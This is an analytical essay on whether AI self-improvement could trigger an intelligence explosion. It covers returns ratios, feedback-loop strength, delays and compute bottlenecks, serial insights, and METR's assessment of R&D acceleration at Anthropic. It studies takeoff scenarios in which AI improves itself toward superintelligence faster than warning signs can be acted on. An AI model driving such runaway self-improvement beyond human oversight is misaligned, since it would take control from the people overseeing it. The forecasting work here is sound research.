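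At first, a returns ratio of 1.2 would be hard to tell from one of 0.8. The first three doublings take about 11 months at 1.2 and 13 months at 0.8, and nobody can measure software efficiency precisely enough to be sure of that difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder, and works much like k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. This number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid while the number is below 1.

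The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.2 again, but each doubling is only about 1.4% shorter than the one before. The solution then reaches infinity in 24 years instead of five.

A sudden increase in the amount of research can matter more than the ratio. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because AI already works about ten times as fast as people and wouldn't stop at night or at weekends. If such researchers replaced people one for one, the fifty-fold increase in labour would make progress about ten times as fast with λ = 0.6. In the last row of the table, the first doubling would then take 12 days instead of four months, and all ten would take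 just over six months, although each would still take longer than the one before.

So a takeoff could be fast by ordinary standards even with a returns ratio below 1. But this requires AI to take over the research all at once. If it takes over gradually, as Christiano expects, much of the tenfold speedup will come before AI can do the whole job.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

The returns ratio is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. When research effort grows just fast enough to offset rising difficulty, progress is steady, and the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If a field doubles its efficiency every year and its research effort every two years, the ratio is 2. If it must double its effort every six months for the same progress, the ratio is 0.5.

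In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) as finding that software and AI algorithms don't sustain their own acceleration either without some further feedback. These findings show that β is above zero, but an intelligence explosion only requires β to be below λ.

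*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report by Eth and Davidson, considers AI that can do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the results. It argues that the feedback from such systems might overcome diminishing returns without any more hardware. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, by one of the report's co-authors, argues that AI could then go from human level to superintelligence in a few months or years. In Davidson and Houlden's (2025) version of the model, people and AI share the research, and AI's share rises as it becomes more efficient.

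These arguments rely on returns ratios that are very uncertain. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that earlier estimates gave a substantial probability of a ratio above 1 in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But they consider the data behind those estimates weak and the models used to produce them misspecified, and they want AI developers to run experiments to measure the ratio.

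Forecasts built on such models inherit the uncertainty. According to *the ai explosion might never happen*, Davidson forecast in 2023 that it would take about three years to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, with an 80% confidence interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

In Jones's equation with AI labour, twice the efficiency means twice the research labour. That isn't true yet, because people still do much of the research and experiments need computing too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort actually rises when efficiency doubles. In their model, the strength of the loop is:

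returns ratio × doublings of research effort for each doubling of efficiency

If this is above 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

They take the returns ratio to be 1, because software efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They also find that doubling training compute, or how efficiently developers use it, adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

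Their best estimate of the actual gain is lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point. By this estimate, each doubling of efficiency brings 0.56 of a doubling in research effort, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

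The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It relies on people's own impressions and covers only employees' work, which is one part of what research requires. In a broader survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge each day implies a gain of more than twofold. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point, which would make the loop 0.28 times as strong as it needs to be.

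An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If AI had no effect on research productivity over the first eight points and then quadrupled it over the last eight, the recent gain would be more than 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Their threshold depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The estimates they list differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining, the main first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. The last two columns of the table assume that research effort triples every year.

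| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns ratio | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency has been growing tenfold every year, even an average gain of 9% would be enough to sustain the loop. That conclusion depends on both the fastest growth estimate and the survey with the highest productivity estimate. With a twofold productivity gain, the loop would fall short in every row. Research effort may also have been growing faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. On balance, the evidence suggests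 that the loop was not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but the figures are too uncertain to rule it out.

More data may not end the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that experts disagree about whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. They start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit both expectations. For example, METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but critics described in *Iron Makes Iron* pointed to the company's fast-growing spending on computing.

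### Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author, argued in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies and eventually to improve itself without human help, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

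The gap is much smaller on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, since a loop with a strength of 0.56 has to become only 1.8 times as strong. Most of the difference could come from different estimates of how much AI helps researchers. In their model, Naam's range corresponds to a productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times over the 16 index points, instead of 4 times. That is near the low end of METR's survey and below what Kwa infers for Anthropic. With a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, the loop would need to be about 4 to 7 times as strong, so Naam's range is somewhat pessimistic but not unreasonable.

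Spending figures are another way to check the strength of the feedback. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers indicates how much its progress depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. If a tenth of the research budget goes to running AI, one more point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%, but 15% is needed, so the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. This matches Naam's range, but the one-tenth share is only an illustration, because the companies publish almost nothing about it.

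By the same calculation, the loop would become ten times as strong if AI's share of the budget rose from a tenth to the whole. With the higher estimate of what a point is worth, the loop would become self-sustaining once AI accounted for about half the budget. With the lower estimate, it would fall just short even if AI accounted for all of it. Full automation could therefore close most or all of the current gap of 5 to 10 times.

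Naam's evidence that full automation is some way off comes largely from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. If a day's work were 32 such tasks with independent outcomes, the models would finish the day without help less than 1% of the time. In METR's tests, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. The tasks and models differ, but the gap is good evidence that benchmarks overstate how long AI can work alone on real research.

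It is weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because AI doesn't have to work alone to speed up research. A researcher who has to correct an AI assistant once an hour may still get twice as much done. Naam also reports that Anthropic's AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks but completes none of them autonomously. Self-improvement could become much stronger even if AI still completed none of these tasks autonomously.

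### Spurts, and the loop through investment

A feedback loop may also be strong only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient almost doubles the efficiency of the whole, but another 100-fold improvement adds only about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of a model. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

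Software progress could accelerate without much effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that make it useful across the economy. If only the narrow abilities improve, the result might be an AI that far exceeds people at programming and mathematics but not at running a company or judging a legal dispute. That would be a limited intelligence explosion, and it would not reach superintelligence unless the narrow gains also improved the broad abilities. This might happen if, for instance, the AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

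The calculations so far have held hardware fixed. In practice, more capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the software loop and the investment loops add together in their model. If the software loop has a strength of 0.56, the investment loops need to contribute only 0.44 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The investment loops therefore make acceleration more likely, but they favour a slower takeoff, because raising money and building data centres take much longer than changing code.

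### The objection from diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad, among others, objects that research gets harder as it advances. An AI might keep getting better at finding improvements and still improve more slowly, because the remaining ones are so much harder to find.

A post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a version of this objection by comparing machine design with chess, where extra computing brings diminishing gains. If a machine's speed of improvement were proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence after time T would grow roughly as T log T, which is only a little faster than a straight line. On that assumption, a machine with an intelligence of 10,000 would improve only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of 100. The post calls it very plausible that machine design is like chess in this way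 but doesn't claim to know. The example refutes Good's "unquestionably" because it satisfies his premises without producing an explosion.

Whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used to measure ability. In chess ratings, a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of winning by a fixed amount. If each doubling of computing adds the same number of points, returns diminish when measured in points but may not when measured in odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so an equation for its growth can give almost any answer, depending on the scale chosen. The condition Cunningham and colleagues use avoids this problem because it compares research effort directly with software efficiency, and the scale for ability cancels out.

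The essay that quotes Patel summarizes more direct evidence from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and they conclude from a model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Both findings are compatible with an intelligence explosion. If progress is measured in points on a capabilities index, and each point takes a fixed percentage more computing than the last, the cost per point will rise even when the returns ratio is well above 1. If ideas are getting harder to find, that implies only that β is above zero, which people who expect an explosion already assume.

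Their main reply is that diminishing returns slow other industries because the number of human researchers grows slowly. Better seeds, for example, did not double the number of agricultural scientists. In AI, each improvement can add to the research labour that looks for the next one, so effort can grow faster than difficulty even when difficulty rises quickly. This is a good answer to the general argument from other industries, but it doesn't show that AI labour will keep ahead of the difficulty. That depends on the returns ratio, which is uncertain.

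The simple equation may also overstate what smarter researchers can add. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who differed only in how often they picked the best available idea instead of choosing at random. Raising that share from 10% to 90% made research up to 8.9 times as fast, but raising it from 90% to 100% made it at most 1.12 times as fast. Better judgement has a limited benefit in this model because researchers can't do better than always picking the best available idea. But the simulated researchers all choose from the same ideas, whereas a smarter researcher might think of ideas the others never would.

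Patel thinks people have missed many easy improvements in AI research. He compares the field with mathematics, where AI has recently made rapid progress by persisting and by connecting ideas from many adjacent fields. He may be right about the near future, but a supply of overlooked improvements is a reason to expect a burst of progress rather than a lasting acceleration. AI that searches 50 times as fast will also use up the easy improvements 50 times as fast. Progress after that depends on whether those improvements make the AI good enough to find the harder ones.

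## Delays, compute and experiments as limits on speed

When an AI finds an overlooked improvement, research speeds up only after a person or another AI has built the improved system. The growth equation leaves out this delay by adding every efficiency gain to the research effort immediately. Ord shows that including the delay changes which kinds of growth are possible.

### Growth in steps

Ord compares a self-improvement loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound gets louder each time it goes round the loop, but each round takes time because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are too short to matter much. In AI, a step can last months or years.

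Suppose a system's ability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate of A². If growth is continuous, each gain immediately speeds up the next, and A reaches infinity after one year. Ord calls this singular growth. Now suppose developers build one new system a year, and its ability exceeds its predecessor's by the square of the predecessor's ability. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3 million. This growth is faster than any exponential, but ability remains finite at every date.

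In the equations economists usually use, any growth faster than exponential is also singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. But if every step takes the same time, growth cannot be singular, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of steps fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

Singular growth therefore requires the steps to get shorter. Let Tₙ be the loop time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if:

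ΣTₙ is finite, and ΣΔAₙ grows without limit

Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, and their total gain must grow without limit. If loop times shrink too slowly, the first condition fails, however large the gains are.

Whether growth is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, doesn't determine how fast it is. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so the growth can't be singular. But it can still be extremely fast. If each round multiplies A by 2^A, starting from A = 1, then A has 620 digits after four rounds, or about two years.

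Now suppose that the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. All the rounds fit into about 101 years and the gains have no limit, so this growth is singular. Yet after a million rounds, which take about 13 years, A has risen by only about 14.

### Solomonoff's shrinking rounds

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those computers takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first two years the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long, and so on, as in the faster version of Good's chain:

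2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The outcome is very different if every round must take at least six months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip.

| Doublings completed | Year, with no minimum | Year, with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 7 |

With the minimum, computers are 16 times as fast in year 4 instead of infinitely fast, and from then on their speed doubles every six months. This is ordinary exponential growth at four times the rate before the AI took over. The first ten doublings take seven years, compared with twenty at the original rate.

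The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time in Solomonoff's model can be finite even if speeds don't double every round. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2, 0.5, 0.22 years and so on, and infinitely many rounds take about 3.3 years in total. If it is only n times as fast, the total has no limit, and the first thousand rounds take 15 years. Ord notes that real chip development has also needed more and more researchers and money, which both models leave out.

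### What a minimum loop time means for takeoff

Ord thinks loop times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving how developers train the model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades. He expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements early, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

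He therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would start out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI took over, the loop time would fall and growth would speed up. Once the loop time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, until the AI approached some limit on its ability.

None of this rules out a takeoff of a year or two. If each round takes three months, eight rounds fit into two years. Doubling efficiency each round would make software 256 times as efficient by the end, and a tenfold gain each round would make it 100 million times as efficient. Ord himself warns that AI that only made research ten times as fast would bring a decade's progress every year, which could be dangerous even if the progress curve kept the same shape.

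A three-month minimum makes a takeoff of a few days hard to explain. Either one round would have to cover nearly the whole distance from human level to superintelligence, or one of the quicker loops would have to contribute much more than Ord expects. His argument counts against the fastest scenarios but barely affects the moderate ones on Bostrom's scale.

It also makes early measurements harder to interpret. If a score grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it will be about 310 times as high after a year, but it will not become infinite on any date. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every later level of ability. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their loop times.

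A measure can reach infinity without the AI becoming superintelligent. Suppose a system does one task a minute and fails at 1% of them, so it runs for an average of 100 minutes between failures. Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000 minutes, and cutting it to zero makes the average infinite. The system has then only become perfectly reliable at tasks it could already do 99% of the time.

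### Steps that don't speed up

A minimum loop time can arise because AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, with 90 spent on planning, coding and analysis and 10 on a training run. If AI does the 90 days' work 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.9 days. The training run still takes 10 days, so the cycle takes 10.9 days and is only about 9 times as fast. Even if the planning, coding and analysis took no time, the cycle would be only 10 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

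If the unchanged part were 1% of the cycle instead of 10%, the maximum speedup would be 100 times instead of 10. It therefore matters whether AI also takes over the tasks that seem hardest to automate.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck emerged. They regard training runs, which can take three months or more, as the most important step that takes a fixed time. If releases came eight and a half months apart, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did, and each needed its own three-month run, making every other step instantaneous would make the cycle less than three times as fast.

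Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using efficiency gains to finish sooner. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a 90-day run takes 9 days, but the new model is no better than it would have been without the gain. To get the full benefit in ability, developers have to let the run last 90 days, so they must divide each efficiency gain between a shorter loop and a better model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

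### Whether labour can replace compute

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. More efficient software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips, so they may have to wait to run experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly argues that in research generally, more computing power can supply more thinking, but AI researchers still have to run experiments and collect data.

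How much this matters depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to staff. If a company responds by using twice as much computing per employee, σ is 1. If it uses four times as much, σ is 2, and if it changes nothing, σ is 0. A common formula for research effort, F, with research computing K and labour L, is:

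F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on computing. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing stays the same, if the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

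When σ is below 1, extra labour soon reaches a ceiling on how much it can speed up progress, but that ceiling can be high. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with γ as the part that doesn't speed up. The maximum speedup is then 2 times if γ is 0.5, and 10 times if γ is 0.1. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a tenfold speedup.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. If σ is above 1, an explosion on fixed hardware requires only a returns ratio above 1, the condition from the growth equation. If σ is below 1, it also requires ideas to get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

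Two ways of estimating σ gave opposite answers. The first counted the raw amount of computing and gave 2.58, which would mean that labour could easily replace computing. Computing had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending toward it, as they would if labour and computing were good substitutes.

The other version covers the case in which only experiments close to the size of the largest models are informative. The largest models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still shifted their spending toward computing, which suggests that staff couldn't replace large experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing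 without extra experiments.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff numbers included people who did no research. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, below the crucial value of 1. They also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. For the version based on large experiments, this amounts to assuming the number of experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong if it did.

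In later work, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing for final training runs. If the categories match, research computing was nine times training computing, not a third of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves bottlenecks in experimental computing to future research.

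An AI company could get much better evidence by giving its teams random amounts of staff and computing and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, to save money, it could instead vary the amount of AI labour or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

One reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, the same chips could run a thousand times as many useful tests. Developers already use results from small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, the tests would have to keep getting smaller as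 the number of AI researchers grew. Also, some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues think better methods of extrapolation are plausible but call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed.

AI could also choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. Each AI model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. There were eight machine-learning tasks, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard.

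Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, matching their results with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty range for its efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then, but the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. These trends are compatible if extra computing brings smaller and smaller gains late in a run, because a slightly better method then saves a lot of computing.

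More thinking also seemed to replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, produce at least 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output before it could wait idly for a result. It began to predict results and to decide when it would abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38% and its total cost by 53%, but the uncertainty range for the efficiency gain includes zero. A model that could predict every result would need no experiments. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, the best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction.

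This gives some support to the view that labour will replace compute, but the tasks were unusually favourable because scoring typically took less than ten minutes and followed a clear rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. Their measure is also based on time, so a model that is twice as efficient finishes in half the time on the same chip. This isn't the same as needing half as many chips, because extra chips allow more experiments to run at once but don't make the result of one available any sooner for planning the next.

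When they put their growth rate into an existing forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They rightly call this a naive extrapolation, because it assumes that results from one chip carry over to research at the largest scale. Better research judgement also can't shorten an experiment that still has to be run.

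Compute may not be the main limit for weaker AI researchers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's Codex wrote research papers on eight topics, then repeated the work on much faster chips. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The paper's explanation is that Codex designed its experiments poorly, so faster chips were little help. A shortage of compute is likely to matter more as AI gets better at designing experiments.

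### Insights that have to come in order

Thinking may also cause delays. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) argues that new insights have to come one at a time, because each depends on understanding the one before. More AI researchers can divide up routine work, but not this sequence of insights. If such insights make up 10% of scientific work and AI speeds up only the rest, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to about tenfold. Liang notes that this fits a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years.

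But a faster mind can get through the series sooner. Suppose superintelligence is 20 successive insights away, and each would take a human researcher six months. An AI thinking at human speed would need ten years, and running a million copies of it wouldn't shorten that. An AI that thought 100 times as fast would need about five weeks. Takeoff would then be fast by the calendar but slow in machine time, since the AI would still have to do ten years' worth of thinking. If each insight also needed a one-week experiment before work on the next could begin, the total would be about 25 weeks, 20 of them spent on experiments.

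Liang's model is simplified, and the claim that copies don't help is too strong because finding an insight often depends partly on luck. Suppose a researcher has the same small chance of success every day, with an average wait of six months. If 100 researchers search independently, the first success comes after about two days on average, and everyone can then start on the next insight. Copies of one AI might all try the same ideas, which would reduce this advantage. They also wouldn't help when understanding a result takes a fixed amount of thought.

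It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on new insights. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 solutions submitted by AI models and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' solutions had none either. Most of them combined published methods, and the rest adjusted or modified existing ones. The tasks were short, so the results can't show whether long-term progress would continue without new ideas, but they suggest that much research can proceed without them.

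Liang concludes that a dangerous AI couldn't quickly develop radically new abilities, and that there would be warning signs. That would be more reassuring if AI thought at human speed. If it thought 100 times faster, warning signs that would have been spread over ten years would all appear within about five weeks, unless experiments or training runs slowed it down.

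## What has been measured inside AI companies

AI companies can see how much slow training runs and scarce chips delay their research, while outsiders can only calculate how much they might. The companies also use their newest models before releasing them, so research may speed up some time before public test scores show it. In autumn 2026, METR examined one company's internal records.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

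METR staff studied AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, and past data on the efficiency of the company's algorithms. They published their findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Before seeing the internal data, METR would have been surprised by a clear acceleration. Research tends to get harder and AI progress depends on growing compute, so a company would probably need a large increase in some other input to speed up. After seeing the data, most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the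 report. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

METR made a narrower estimate using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

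An analyst calculates a ratio like this by plotting each model's score against its date, fitting one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to the later ones, and dividing the second slope by the first. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. At that rate, Anthropic needed nearly two years to gain the points it now gains in one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying the company appears to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

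The interval is wide partly because the second line covers only one year. If the recent slope were based on just two models a year apart, a 3-point error in one score would move the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7 or 2.1. Using more models averages out some of this error, but not an error that affects all the recent ones.

### What could distort the ratio

The ratio depends as much on the slow period as on the fast one. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a more typical rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, the same recent scores would give a ratio of only 1.45.

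The index also relies on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming problems with tests. AI can help most with research on these tasks, because it can try many changes and see immediately which ones work. Anthropic may therefore have sped up less on work whose quality is hard to judge. The index could also err in the opposite direction, since according to METR, growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in what models can do in the real world.

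METR's data include models that the public has never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three from 2026, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gave an acceleration of about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because METR had data on newer models.

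Including unreleased models makes sense for measuring how fast the company is moving now, but the result depends on how analysts date them. Suppose they dated older models by their release and the newest by the end of its training, two months before it could have been released. If they dated the newest by its earliest possible release instead, the last 29 points would have taken 14 months, or about 25 points a year, and the ratio would fall to 1.6.

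These problems are harder to assess because much of the evidence is not public. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

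Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show rivals how to go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. His agreement is some evidence, since he has seen information the public hasn't, but he isn't disinterested. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors even if it worries regulators.

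METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The agreement lets METR publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

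### How much of the speedup comes from AI

A company can speed up without a feedback loop if it hires more researchers, buys more compute or happens to find a better training method. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a change in pace only if its growth had also changed.

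METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be making its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), rather than twice as fast.

The 80% depends on a judgement about what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, which nobody observed. This is especially hard to judge for training methods, because a researcher who finds a better method with an AI assistant might otherwise have found it a month later or never. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, which implies that AI's share has grown since.

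Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for each person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

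Both figures could be right. If half of a research cycle went 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole cycle would go only 1.85 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. But the polls can't establish that this happened. METR (2026) had already criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, in a May review of the company's February risk report. The review also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

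The same review objected that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might greatly speed up research before then. The later assessment supports this objection. Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Early in Christiano's gradual takeoff, AI would likewise add a good deal to research while people still did the parts it couldn't.

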